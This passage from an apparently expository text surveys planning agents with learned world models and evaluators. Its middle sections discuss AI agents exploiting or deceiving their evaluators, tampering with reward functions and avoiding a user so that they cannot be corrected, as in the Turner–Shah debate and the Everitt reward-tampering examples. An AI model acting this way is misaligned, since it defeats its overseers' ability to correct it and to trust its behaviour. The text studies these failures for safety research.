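Errors in the world model can mislead a search in the same way. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) compares the resulting plan to an adversarial image, a meaningless pattern adjusted until a classifier confidently labels it a cat. Tian, Wen and Li studied planners that score each plan by the distance between its predicted outcome and a target picture. After every round of a search, they ran the current best plan in the simulator and measured the distance between its actual outcome and the target. Any difference between the two distances comes from the world model's prediction.

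In a task called Wall, an agent has to pass through a door into another room. The planner used CEM with DINO-WM, a published world model that predicts the features of future images. Its plans succeeded on 56 percent of problems after 11 rounds of search, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60. The predicted distance to the target fell throughout the search, but the true distance rose after round 11. By round 30, the planner failed on 52 percent of the problems it had solved in an earlier round.

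Tian and colleagues traced this to a mistake in the training data. The recorded positions showed the agent moving one unit for each unit of action, but the images showed it moving two. The world model therefore underestimated how far each action would move the agent, and the search found plans with oversized actions that seemed to end at the target. Further training on corrected positions raised the final success rate to 82 percent.

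The problem also occurred beyond this data set. Seven of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner lost between 14 and 68 percent of the problems they had solved at some point in the search. These seven included both CEM and MPPI and all three world models tested. The other six lost at most 8 percent.

The predictions gave little sign of which plans would fail. Tian and colleagues measured how well different scores separated failing plans from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predicted distance to the target reached 0.51 on Wall, and the best test based on predictions reached 0.56. The search had selected plans whose predicted endings looked like the target, so the predicted endings of bad plans looked as realistic as those of good ones.

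Their remedy, the *round-trip check*, compares each plan with its own prediction:

1. The world model predicts the states that a plan will pass through, one for every block of five actions.
2. A small second network, trained on the recorded data, looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total movement commanded between them.
3. The planner compares this estimate with the total that the plan contains, and lowers the plan's score if they differ.

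A plan gets a lower score if it commands a large movement to the right but the predicted states look like the result of a small one. The check uses the total of the five actions because many different sequences lead from one state to the same next state, so the individual actions can't be recovered from the states.

The check raised success on Wall from 39 to 76 percent, and from 56 to 94 percent with MPPI and a different world model. On a cube-moving task, success rose from 64 to 79 percent. The check added at most 3.1 percent to planning time in the two cases where the researchers reported it. But it lowered success in five of the six combinations that had lost few problems, in one case from 67 to 52 percent. Before adding the check, an engineer therefore needs to test whether a planner has the problem by carrying out its plans after each round on a few dozen test cases.

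### When more search helps

Many planners fail because they search too little. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) compared a CEM search of 320 plans with the standard search of 9,000. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, the larger search raised success from 12.5 to 67.4 percent with the same world model and scoring. In *IMWM* (2026), replacing the learned world model with the true dynamics barely improved a planner with limited search, because the planner still failed to find good plans.

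In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguished search failures from scoring failures by having the planner score a known solution to each task. If the solution scored better than every plan the search had tried, the search was at fault. Otherwise, the planner had overrated a plan that failed.

With DINO-WM on PushT, 29 of 34 failures were search failures, while none of the 67 failures on Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, were. When Jia and colleagues applied the distance measure to real outcomes on Metaworld, it separated successes from failures well, scoring 0.94 on a scale from 0.5 to 1, so the measure itself was not the problem. It scored 0.54 when applied to predicted outcomes.

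A larger search helped where the diagnosis implied it would. With four times as many plans, the number of problems solved rose from 62 to 70 of 96 on PushT and fell from 45 to 43 of 112 on Metaworld. Results with a second world model fit the diagnosis less clearly, because the number solved on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, though that rise could be due to chance.

The type of failure also depends on the world model's accuracy. Jia and colleagues kept the PushT task and the planner unchanged but stored DINO-WM's prediction network with fewer bits per number. Overrated plans caused 22 percent of the failures at full precision, 80 percent at 6 bits, and all of them at 3 bits.

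Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, improved the search without making it larger. The standard planner chooses each of the five actions in a block independently, so the actions tend to cancel out and the block seldom moves the agent far. In the training data, neighbouring actions were usually similar. When the planner chose one action per block and repeated it, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts, and results improved in all nine combinations of world model and task.

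Yin and colleagues conclude that at least 55 percent of the original failures came from the search, or at least 38 percent after allowing for chance. They count selecting an overrated plan as a search failure if a different search would have avoided it. Repeating actions makes plans more like the training data, so part of the gain may come from avoiding the world model's mistakes. When they tried the same change with a planner that carries out a single sampled plan, it did worse on PushT, where 35 percent of the planned movements went beyond the range of the training data, compared with fewer than 1 percent with CEM.

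Even after a successful search, the planner may be unable to rank its last few options. In Zhang and Li's maze tests, the top-scored plan at the end of the large search succeeded in 75.7 percent of attempts, and a random plan from the same final batch succeeded in 76.9 percent. Earlier rounds had already used whatever useful information the scores contained. With the small search, the top-scored plan did much better than a random one, but the planner still often missed a successful plan. The final batch contained at least one in 90.3 percent of attempts, while the top-scored plan succeeded in 56.2 percent.

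### How accurate a world model has to be

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether any imperfect world model could be safe to plan with. It treats a world model as exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

- π is worth more than π′ in reality, and
- π′ is worth more than π according to the world model.

The definition concerns only how the two policies are ranked. In the corridor with the wall, for example, a world model that omitted the wall would assign a value of 3.87 to walking right and 1 to walking left, although walking right is worth 0.

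The main result is that almost every imperfect world model is exploitable. It applies to any set of policies that may choose actions at random, provided the set includes all small variations of at least one policy. On such a set, a world model is safe only if it ranks every pair of policies correctly or gives every policy the same value, in which case it is useless for planning. If a model gives equal values to some policies that truly differ in value, but not to all policies, it must also reverse the true order of some other pair.

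The proof considers small changes to a policy. If a change raises the policy's real value but lowers its value in the world model, the policies before and after the change form an exploitable pair. If no such change exists, the real and modeled rankings of policies must be identical. The same argument applies to an agent with a perfect world model and an imperfect reward function. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not help, because that set also contains small variations.

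The result says less about practice than its title suggests. It shows that a misleading pair exists, but the planner may never compare those two policies, and the difference between them may be tiny. The paper therefore also considers exploitation above a tolerance ε, where reality and the world model each see a difference of more than ε, in opposite directions. This leads to a *safe horizon*. For rewards between 0 and 1, no such pair exists as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

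*H* = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Here δ is the world model's largest error in predicted probabilities, for any state and action. If δ is 0.01 and the designer tolerates a difference of 1, which is the largest reward available in one step, the safe horizon is 11 steps. If δ is 0.0001, it is 101 steps. Planning about ten times further ahead therefore requires a world model a hundred times more accurate. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding that an agent with little data should plan over a shorter horizon.

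No better guarantee is possible from δ alone, but δ depends only on the model's worst prediction. A world model that predicts one wrong outcome with certainty, like the one that omits the wall, has a δ of 1 even if it is right everywhere else. The safe horizon is then only 1 + ε steps. Few learned world models could meet a standard based on their worst error, but many still allow good planning over longer horizons because their worst errors are in situations the planner rarely reaches.

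### Remedies

Searching less is the simplest remedy, but it gives up the benefit of planning. Bakshi and Bose tried to set the strength of the search based on the evaluator's measured accuracy. They ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals by true return, checked how often the evaluator agreed, and used their theorem to calculate the temperature from that rate. The table compares this method with other remedies on the drawer task, where the imitating policy alone had a return of 898.

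| Remedy | Program-labelled pairs | Human-labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (hard search) | 504, opened in 11 of 20 runs | 216, opened in 0 of 20 |
| Five evaluators, with lower scores where they disagree | 801, opened in 10 of 10 | 261, opened in 1 of 10 |
| Temperature set from 100 ranked pairs | 840, opened in 50 of 50 | 852, opened in 50 of 50 |
| Half the labels from the planner's own attempts | 834, opened in 8 of 10 | not tested |

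Measuring first was the safest remedy, but with the human labels it worked by turning the search off. None of the remedies in the table did better than the imitating policy alone, but two other approaches did. Training on 2,000 program-labelled pairs raised the return to 948, and labelling the planner's own attempts while also using five evaluators raised it to 975. Both improved the evaluator's information instead of only limiting the damage from its mistakes. More labels were not always enough. On the plate task, hard search with 2,000 pairs still had a return of only 319.

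The measurement also needs an independent judge, because one who shares the evaluator's mistakes can't reveal them. When the researcher who labelled the training pairs also ranked the 100 proposals, the planner relied too heavily on the evaluator and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened the drawer in all 10.

Disagreement among several evaluators has a similar weakness, because evaluators trained on the same labels make some of the same mistakes. In these tests, disagreement underestimated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. Several world models can share mistakes too. On Wall, penalising disagreement among five of them raised success from 39 to 61 percent, less than the round-trip check did.

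A planner can also stay close to behaviour people have recorded. Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 recorded movements whose starts and ends best matched the task, and executed their average without using the world model. This solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld problems, while letting a world model choose among the same 30 solved at most 87. The method needs many demonstrations and the target position of the robot's hand. Most of its advantage over a search that started from the demonstrations came from placing the hand correctly. The method works badly when the route has to be precise. On Wall, the averaged plans solved 3 of 64 problems because the recorded agents had passed through the door at different times.

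Hard limits are another option. Younger trained a network to estimate the robot's distance from the nearest hazard and required every simulated step to stay outside a margin. Between 93 and 98 percent of the real violations followed a plan that had already broken this rule in simulation, which the planner used because it had found no better one. Stopping in such cases might prevent most violations, but Younger's planner did not do this. It broke the safety rules in 21 percent of attempts, compared with 25 percent for MPPI and CEM, a difference that could be due to chance.

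Replanning helps mainly with errors in the world model. In Zhang and Li's maze, it raised success from 77.1 to 91.0 percent. On Wall, a planner that stopped each search after 10 rounds reached 88 percent with its second plan, almost the same as with the round-trip check. An agent that ends up on the wrong side of a wall can see that it is far from the target and try again. But if the evaluator gives the wrong place a high score, replanning does not help, because the agent already scores highly there. Bakshi and Bose's planners replanned at every step and still did not open the drawer.

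### The objective that the agent pursues

In the drawer experiment, training the evaluator was meant to give the agent the goal of opening the drawer. Under hard search with the program's labels, the arm moved to a corner of the workspace that no recording had visited, and stayed there. The evaluator's score for what the robot did rose sharply as the true return fell, so the agent was succeeding by the evaluator's standard. The agent resembles the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, except that here the search found the unintended objective in a region where training had never tested the evaluator.

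With the human-labelled evaluator, the arm failed in a different way. It pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle, and the evaluator's score for the episode fell along with the true return. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the planner pursuing plans that scored highly when it chose them but not when it replanned. Such an agent maximises something at each step but does not bring about any outcome that its evaluator favours, so saying that it has a hidden goal would overstate how goal-directed it is.

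World-model errors usually cause failures of this less purposeful kind, but they can also redirect an agent. In a test from *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), the agent had to go to whichever of two goals was active, and the researchers added noise to the variable indicating which one was. The agent succeeded in 197 of 240 attempts, but in 35 it ended in a hazard. In the examples the paper traces, it had committed to the inactive goal and walked into the hazard. The world model's total prediction error did not reveal the problem.

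A planning agent's objective therefore depends on how hard it searches as well as on its evaluator. Under gentle search, the drawer robot stayed close to what the imitating policy would have done, so most of its apparent goal came from that policy. Under hard search, the evaluator's scores mainly determined what the robot did, including scores that nobody had checked. Lowering the temperature or adding samples can change what the agent does with the drawer, even though its evaluator and world model stay the same.

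## Does the agent pursue outcomes or the evaluator's score?

When the drawer robot moved its arm to a corner that the evaluator overrated, an observer could describe it as trying to open the drawer but judging badly, or as trying to get a high score and succeeding. A single decision fits both descriptions. They imply different behavior when the agent can choose how widely to search or can alter the evaluator itself.

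In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing partly with Garrett Baker, argued that engineers could easily build an agent of the second kind while intending the first. Suppose they want an AI to make an enormous number of diamonds. They train an evaluator to estimate how many diamonds a plan would produce, and a planner to find the plans that the evaluator rates highest. Turner calls this *grader optimization*, meaning that the evaluator's output is the main or only thing the agent optimises. The argument runs as follows:

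1. The planner has learned exactly what its designers asked, so its only aim is to find the plan with the highest rating.
2. The evaluator is imperfect, so some plans get high ratings without producing diamonds.
3. There are so many possible plans that the highest ratings will go to ones that fool the evaluator.
4. Nothing in the planner's aim counts against such a plan, so a capable planner will look for one.
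5. The evaluator would therefore have to be right about every plan the agent could think of, and a cleverer agent can think of more.

The third step requires more than an imperfect evaluator. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, a wider search kept finding better plans, even though the evaluator overrated them more. Turner's argument requires a few plans whose ratings are wrong by far more than the differences between plans that don't exploit the evaluator. That is plausible when the agent can write text or code and the evaluator is a person or a neural network. In one of Turner's examples, a group of people spends thousands of years working out how many diamonds a plan would make. Some long sequence of actions would impair their thinking, causing them to stop early and write down a huge number.

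Turner is about 95 percent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent planner, and about 90 percent confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. Choosing a simpler goal, such as planting flowers or petting dogs, does not seem to remove the weakness, which Turner takes as a sign that the difficulty comes from the design.

The argument is about what the trained agent aims at, so it isn't an objection to using ratings as reward during training. It also applies even if the agent doesn't interfere with any physical device. For example, if a plan's rating were the one Albert Einstein would give it after thinking about it for a while, a planner could still search for plans that would fool him.

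### Being guided by a score

Turner and Baker illustrate the difference with a mother whose son is misbehaving at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing what she would rate that way. At first, he would act the same in either case.

As the first boy gets smarter, he notices that his mental model of his mother rates plans slightly higher if they keep him near the gym teacher, whom she has a crush on. Much later, he works out that if he writes a strange string of symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model gives a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second boy has no reason to look for such plans.

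Both boys judge plans before acting, so they don't differ in whether they have an evaluator. Turner describes someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. They use the rating to choose a plan, but their aim is to have a good day out. If their only goal in life were to find the plan they would rate as the most fun, they would be optimising the rating.

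A commenter on Turner's argument distinguished two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the agent carries out plans because its evaluator scores them highly, which is true of practically any planner. The second is that the agent has a representation of its own evaluator and plans to get a high output from it. Turner replied that he found nothing to disagree with.

The corridor agent fits only the first description. Its world model contains cells and exits but no evaluator, so it cannot make plans about its scores. The drawer robot's simulator contained an arm and a drawer but no evaluator either, yet its search still found the evaluator's mistakes. Exploiting an evaluator's errors is poor evidence that an agent has its score as a goal, because a wide search will do this whatever the agent's world model contains.

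Turner also sketched a program for an agent that does aim at diamonds. It proposes changes to a plan, predicts their consequences with a world model, and scores those consequences with an internal evaluator that responds to diamonds. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked why this program was not optimising its evaluator's output, since the only purpose of the changes was to raise that output. Later in the exchange, Turner understood Shah to agree with him that the program was not optimising its evaluator's output, but that an agent aiming at human approval would be.

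That program has the same parts as the planners described here. By Turner's standard, an agent built from a world model, a planner and a learned evaluator does not necessarily pursue scores. But Turner separately objects to any agent that searches all possible plans for the highest-rated one, even if the rating comes from the agent's own evaluator, because such a search also finds the plans that the evaluator overrates most.

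### Would an agent avoid fooling itself?

According to Turner, an agent that aims to produce diamonds and knows its judgement can fail would not want to run such a search. It would expect the winning plan to be one that it wrongly rates highly and that yields few diamonds.

In an invented example, a narrow search finds a plan that is rated at 50 diamonds and produces 50. A wide search finds a plan rated at 1,000, but 99 out of 100 plans rated that high produce nothing, and the other produces 1,000. The wide search therefore yields 10 diamonds on average. An agent that aims at diamonds chooses the narrow search, while an agent that aims at high ratings chooses the wide one, even though the rating it finds is probably wrong.

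Turner describes the second boy managing his own thinking this way. His friends are talking about a video game before school, and he predicts that he will daydream through his maths class if he stays. He wants to work hard, so he finds an excuse to leave.

Besides a good goal, this requires a world model that includes the agent's own evaluator and the kinds of mistake it makes, and the agent has to be able to decide how to search. Standard planners have neither, and an engineer fixes the number of plans and the temperature in advance. Bakshi and Bose used 100 independently ranked pairs to set the temperature, an adjustment that Turner expects a reflective agent to make for itself. An agent could not have learned from its own scores alone that it needed to search less.

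Even a reflective agent can overrate a plan by accident. One commenter imagined the second boy reading some popular neuroscience, concluding that an operation would make him more hard-working, and dying after a friend performs it at his request. Turner accepted that this could happen, but he expects such errors to be rarer and less extreme because the boy is not looking for plans that he would overrate. That seems right for an agent that meets the conditions, but the debate contains no evidence about how readily training would produce one.

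### When training misses its target

Shah accepts that a planner could fool its evaluator, but doubts that the alternative is safer, because any capable AI will carry out plans that some process has strongly selected. If that process selects for something slightly different from what people wanted, the results can be bad, whatever the AI's internal design. In the alternative design, training may give the agent the wrong goal.

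Shah describes a third boy, who values working hard at challenging things. He enrols in harder and harder courses, and his grades keep falling. An engineer training a diamond-making AI might likewise mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI for it, teaching it to value pictures. Or the AI might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, in which case it would make diamonds in training but later fill the universe with clear quartz.

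Turner replied that an agent's values do not have to be perfect. People love their mothers, for example, though there is no exactly correct version of that love. An agent that lost one of the many habits that steer it towards diamonds would miss some opportunities but could still make plenty of diamonds. Shah answered that the worry was about an agent whose goal is complete and stable but wrong, as in the quartz example, rather than one that had lost part of its values.

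Another commenter said that Turner was asking how a trained agent should make decisions, while Shah was asking how to get it to make them that way. Both designs face the second problem, since training can produce a faulty evaluator or a planner with the wrong aim. Only the score-seeking design has the further problem that the agent works against its evaluator. Shah was not persuaded that two problems must be worse than one, because that depends on their size. He also thought both would require much the same tools, since an overseer who can't tell when a plan is bad can't reward the right plans in training either.

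Turner shows that score-seeking adds a way to fail, but not that the alternative is safer overall. Shah's reply is enough to keep us from concluding that it is. The CoinRun value function is a small example of the failure Shah describes, since training alone had made it assign high value to the wrong thing.

Turner points out that real agents compare only a handful of plans. Shah replies that this alone gives no protection, because those plans are not random. If a million ideas have already been filtered down to three, most of the selection happened before the evaluator scored any plans, and whether the three are safe depends on what the filtering favoured. Choosing among a few options can also do harm without any earlier filtering, as it did when the drawer robot chose among only 16 noisy copies of an action.

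Byrnes objected that Turner's case holds only against simple evaluators that are never updated and consider only consequences. An evaluator could also give a plan a lower score for seeming underhanded. It could compare each plan with a billion graded examples, so that a few bad examples made little difference. After the two talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to unclear writing and added a definition of grader optimization as making the evaluator's output the main or only thing optimized.

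Shah similarly argued that the evaluator only needs to be good enough that this particular planner cannot exploit it. An evaluator given only the finished plan might approve releasing a certain DNA sequence into a pond without any information about what the sequence did. One that was also given the reasoning behind the plan would be much harder to exploit. It could also reject plans that made the agent smarter without strengthening the evaluator to match.

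Turner had anticipated some of this. An alarm for suspicious plans becomes part of the evaluator, so it too has to work on every plan. Improving the planner and the evaluator together does not help if the planner understands how the evaluator works, because judging a plan is no easier than writing one when the writer is trying to deceive the judge. These answers are strong when the evaluator stays fixed while the planner improves, but weaker when people can find the errors in time. Labelling the planner's own attempts could help in the drawer experiment because failed attempts did no lasting harm, but the new label would come too late if the plan could not be undone.

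### Judging by the present evaluator or predicting its later score

If a plan would change the evaluator, the agent needs a rule for which version's scores count. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its evaluator returns the latest reward, between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces the evaluator with one that always returns 1.

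One rule is to predict the later score by adding up the scores that the agent's evaluator will give at each future step, even if the evaluator has changed by then. Under this rule the command is the best possible move, because with γ = 0.9 it guarantees a total of 10, the maximum.

The other rule is to score every predicted step with the present evaluator. The agent then predicts that after the command it will have no reason to play well and will win fewer games. The present evaluator gives those futures low scores, so the agent does not use the command.

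Everitt and colleagues prove that the first rule makes replacing the evaluator an optimal choice. Under the second rule, an agent that starts out choosing optimally will make only harmless changes to itself, provided it predicts how each change would alter its later behaviour. An agent that uses today's scores but doesn't predict this is indifferent to changing itself and could do itself damage by accident. The theorem for the second rule covers every optimal way of acting. According to Everitt and colleagues, a similar earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed only that at least one optimal way of acting leaves the evaluator alone.

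A small game from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, shows how far apart the rules can be. An agent can push one diamond and two rocks into a goal area. The designers want +1 point per step for each diamond there and −1 for each rock, but by mistake the game starts with these values reversed. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects them. Two other squares let the agent flip either value itself. Once everything is in place, the options give these scores per step:

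| What the agent does | Later evaluator's score | Present evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Flips the diamond value to +1 and delivers everything | 3 | 1 |
| Changes nothing and delivers the two rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Lets the user correct it and delivers the diamond | 1 | −1 |

An agent that predicts later scores tampers with the values, while one that judges by its present evaluator delivers the rocks but keeps away from the user so that nobody can correct it. The corridor agent was also judging by its present evaluator when it took a detour round the engineer. This way of judging prevents this kind of tampering, but it also leads the agent to preserve any mistakes the evaluator already has.

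Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that does deliver the diamond. It judges plans by its present evaluator and assumes that this evaluator will control all its later actions too. It therefore expects no gain or loss from being corrected, so it does not avoid the user. After the user corrects it, it plans with the new values. But it will not protect its evaluator from accidents either.

The results assume that the evaluator scores only the state of the world and that its contents have no direct effect on the world. If other people could inspect the evaluator, for example, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. For an agent that considers how changing the evaluator would affect its own later behaviour, the results also assume that the evaluator's contents carry no information about what will happen next.

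Another design treats the user's corrections as evidence about a goal that is fixed but unknown. If this agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect. However, its designers have to specify in advance how corrections relate to the true goal, and a mistake there could make the agent ignore a valid correction. It might also seek information in unwelcome ways, such as forcibly interrogating the user.

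Planners with a learned evaluator are hard to classify under either rule. They follow the second rule when they compare rollouts, because they use their current scores. But training moved those scores towards the rewards the agent actually received. If the agent tampered with its reward during training and received more of it, training would have raised the score for tampering, and the current evaluator would then give plans that involve tampering a high score. The second rule therefore helps only against kinds of tampering that the evaluator has not already learned to score highly.

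Judging futures by the present evaluator also does not solve the diamond problem, because it removes one motive for replacing the evaluator but not the motive for deceiving it. The first boy judges every future by his current model of his mother and has no wish to alter that model, yet he still ends up at the blackboard. Everitt and colleagues give a similar warning about their chess example. Their theorem does not establish that the agent has any reason to leave the chess program alone, and by changing that program the agent could receive high rewards for games it had not won.

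### Goals in the plan proposer

So far, all the preferences have been in the evaluator, but a trained network that proposes the candidates could have tendencies of its own. In 2025 the commenter Towards_Keeperhood raised an extreme version of this beneath *steve2152's Shortform* (Byrnes, 2019). Suppose the part of an AI that generates plans comes to contain a planning agent with different goals, which understands its situation, is smarter than the evaluator, and does most of its reasoning where the evaluator has no access to it. This agent could propose plans that serve its own goals and that the evaluator rates highly, even if the reward was right and the evaluator had learned it accurately.

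Byrnes thinks a hidden planner is unlikely to arise. Engineers would design the world model to search for good descriptions of the world, which is a much narrower search than one through all possible computer programs. A hidden planner would also have to rebuild machinery, such as rollouts and value learning, that the engineers had already supplied in a more efficient form. He also thinks the problem would be easy to mitigate if it did arise. He worries far more about the ordinary case, in which every part works as intended and the resulting plan is harmful.

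The commenter then proposed a gradual route. If the world model gets better than the evaluator at predicting which plans will achieve the agent's stated goals, the evaluator might learn to copy those predictions because doing so has led to more reward. The goals directing the agent's behaviour would then be beliefs stored in the world model, and the evaluator would only pass them on.

Byrnes replied that the world model and the evaluator do different jobs. When someone considers picking the lock on a cabinet to get the candy inside, the world model predicts whether this will work. The evaluator only has to rate eating candy as good, so it needs no information about locks. Merely writing down a goal does not make the evaluator rate it as good. If Byrnes declared that his "utility" was the share of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons, raising that share would still seem pointless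 to him.

He also expects continued learning to correct an evaluator that relies on the wrong thing. Someone who has always loved jazz but is now depressed may put on a record, find that it brings no pleasure, and learn not to bother while the mood lasts. Similarly, an evaluator that predicted reward for following a stored goal would lower its score for doing so when no reward came. The commenter accepted this point for one version of the proposal, in which the evaluator rewards productive thinking whatever its goal.

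Byrnes's case against a hidden planner depends on engineers building the proposer for a narrow purpose. It is weaker when a language model proposes the agent's actions, because the model's earlier training may have taught it to plan and to favour some outcomes over others. His case against the gradual route depends on reward continuing after training and arriving before the damage is done.

A milder version of the problem can arise without a hidden planner. If a planner had used the CoinRun agent's policy as its proposer and the agent's value function as its evaluator, the two would have had different goals. The evaluator can only rank the plans it receives. Suppose the cup robot's proposer learned from people who always left the cabinet door open. If all of its plans end with the door open, the door stays open even if the evaluator would have scored a plan that shut it higher.

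## Is this goal-directedness designed in or emergent?

Engineers wrote the cup robot's search procedure, but none of them specified that a clear counter should score well. Asking whether such a robot is goal-directed "by design" therefore mixes two questions: whether someone built the search for good outcomes, and whether someone specified which outcomes count as good.

A feature of an agent exists *by design* if a person wrote it into the program or supplies it when the agent runs, and is *emergent* if training produced it. Engineers can expect an emergent feature. When they train an evaluator, they expect it to favour some futures over others, and usually have particular futures in mind, but the preference is still emergent because it comes from training.

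One way to separate what was designed in from what emerged is to imagine resetting every trained parameter in the system to a random value, since only the designed parts would survive. MuZero's tree search would still run and favour the moves with the highest scores, but the scores would be arbitrary. A model-free network that had learned to plan would lose both its search and its goal.

The reset MuZero would not be goal-directed in any useful sense, because its world model would predict nonsense and it could not reliably bring about any outcome. Its designers built the search, but the search produces goal-directed behaviour only after training has supplied usable predictions and scores.

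### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Example | Who can read the goal? | How does someone change it? | What happens in unfamiliar situations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built search, written goal | Tic-tac-toe program that searches to the end of the game | Anyone who can read the code | Edit the rule | It adapts at once, if it has the right rules |
| Built search, target supplied at run time, learned scorer | Maze agent with a target picture | The user, though not how the scorer measures closeness | Supply another target | It keeps the target but may misjudge which states are closer |
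| Built search, evaluator learned from reward | MuZero | Nobody directly, though engineers can read the reward and check individual scores | Change the reward and retrain | It pursues whatever scores highly, using less accurate predictions |
| Neither search nor goal built in | Model-free network that learns to plan | Nobody directly; observers have to infer it | Retrain | It depends on what training produced |

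The tic-tac-toe example in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Rohin Shah, 2018) compares two players that play exactly the same way. One knows the rules and uses *minimax*, which plays out every possible continuation, assumes that the opponent will always make the most damaging reply, and takes the move with the best guaranteed result. A game lasts at most nine moves, so the search can reach the end and needs no learned evaluator. The other player looks up its move in a giant table.

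If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly, because its search uses the new scores for finished games. The table player keeps completing lines and loses to almost anyone. For Shah, the point of attributing a goal to an agent is that an observer can then predict what the agent will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve the goal.

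A goal written by a program's designers is easy to inspect, but it can still be the wrong goal. For example, a chess program that evaluates positions by counting pieces has a fully designed goal, yet it could pursue that goal and still lose games.

Destrade and colleagues' agent gets its goal from the user, as a picture of the place to reach. Its search is built in, but its evaluator was trained on random movements. Training used many different targets, with a one-point penalty for each step spent away from the target, so the evaluator learned to estimate distances to targets in general. A user can therefore send the agent somewhere else by supplying another picture.

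The researchers trained this agent in five maze layouts and tested it in others. Their best version reached 63 percent of its targets, compared with 54 percent for the best model trained without the step costs. When the agent failed, it still had the target the user had chosen but could not reach it.

One reason they give is that discounting makes the scores far from the target nearly equal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is 1 point at one step from the target and 1.9 at two steps, which is an easy difference to learn. At 50 and 51 steps, the penalties are 9.948 and 9.954, so a tiny error can make the wrong direction look better.

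Schrittwieser and colleagues specified what counts as success in MuZero's board games by setting the reward to +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. But that specification exists only in the training signal. During play, the planner relies on rewards and values that the network predicts from its own hidden states. These states have "no semantics of environment state attached", and training shapes them only to predict rewards, values and moves. An engineer can therefore get the network's score for any position but cannot look up which features of the position produced it.

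If MuZero had learned tic-tac-toe and someone then reversed the rules so that three in a row loses, changing the reward would have no effect until engineers retrained it. Training took a million batches of positions for the original board games. Reversing the sign of the trained scores would not work either. If X is to move and has two in a row with the third square empty, the position scores 1 because X can win at once. The reversed score is −1, as if X had already lost, but under the new rules X may be able to play safely on another square.

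In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how well MuZero's world model predicts the rewards of unfamiliar behaviour. They trained agents to balance a pole, land a simulated spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout, then compared the model's predicted rewards with those the same actions actually earned. The predictions got worse as the behaviour moved away from the policy that had collected the training data, which limited how far planning could improve on what the agent already did.

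MuZero's policy network partly compensates for the world model's errors by steering the search towards moves that the model predicts more accurately. This also makes the search less likely to find unusual solutions, so in a new situation such an agent may keep the goal it learned in training but be poor at finding new ways to reach it.

A model-free network has no built-in search or written goal. If it plans, it learned to do so in training, which experiments with the puzzle game Sokoban suggest is possible. It might also bring about an outcome without planning. The wiki entry *Goal-Directedness* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, uses *implicit goal-directedness* for agents that have no internal representation of a goal but whose policies still drive the environment towards a particular state. The behaviour of such an agent can look like that of one that plans.

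### Is "goal-directed" another word for "model-based"?

If goal-directedness were the same as model-based RL, a designer could decide whether an agent is goal-directed by including a world model or leaving it out. Adam Shimi (2020) raised this possibility in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* after reading Sutton and Barto's textbook. According to the textbook, goal-directed behaviour in psychology is controlled by knowledge of what goals are worth and what actions lead to, while a habit is triggered by a stimulus and then runs more or less automatically. The textbook compares goal-directed behaviour to agents with a world model and habits to agents without one.

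A rat in a maze could learn from experience which turn to take at each junction, or it could learn a map of the maze and where the food is. If a passage closes, a rat with the map can choose another route as soon as it finds out, while a rat that learned only the turns has to relearn them.

Shah replied that agents with a world model are typically goal-directed, but that strong model-free agents seem goal-directed too. His examples were the board-game program AlphaZero with its search removed, and OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. He sees a smooth spectrum between habit and goal-directed thinking.

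Shimi then asked whether how an agent uses its model might matter more than whether it has one. For example, an agent might be less goal-directed if it never updated its model when the environment changed. Shah agreed, but suggested that an agent might not need a model at all, since it can get through many mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall. Shimi thought that an agent which had learned this rule would probably have inferred it from a model of mazes. Shah had meant an agent whose programmer wrote the rule in, and he still found that agent somewhat goal-directed.

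Shah's game-playing examples show that an agent doesn't need a *built-in* world model, but not that it can do without one, since a large network might learn its own. The wall-follower has no model, and it handles far fewer situations. If it starts beside a free-standing block of wall, it circles the block for ever, whereas an agent with a map would walk away. This fits Shah's view that the difference is one of degree, because both the wall-follower and the planner reach the exit in many mazes, but the planner does so in more.

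Building a search into a system is not enough to make it goal-directed either. Shah describes an agent that searches through its possible actions and chooses one whose name begins with the letter A. Its criterion is written down but doesn't depend on what the actions do. Another commenter on Shimi's post concluded more generally that whether a system is an agent depends on how well that description fits it, not on the concepts its programmers had in mind.

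### A separate name for optimizers that training produces

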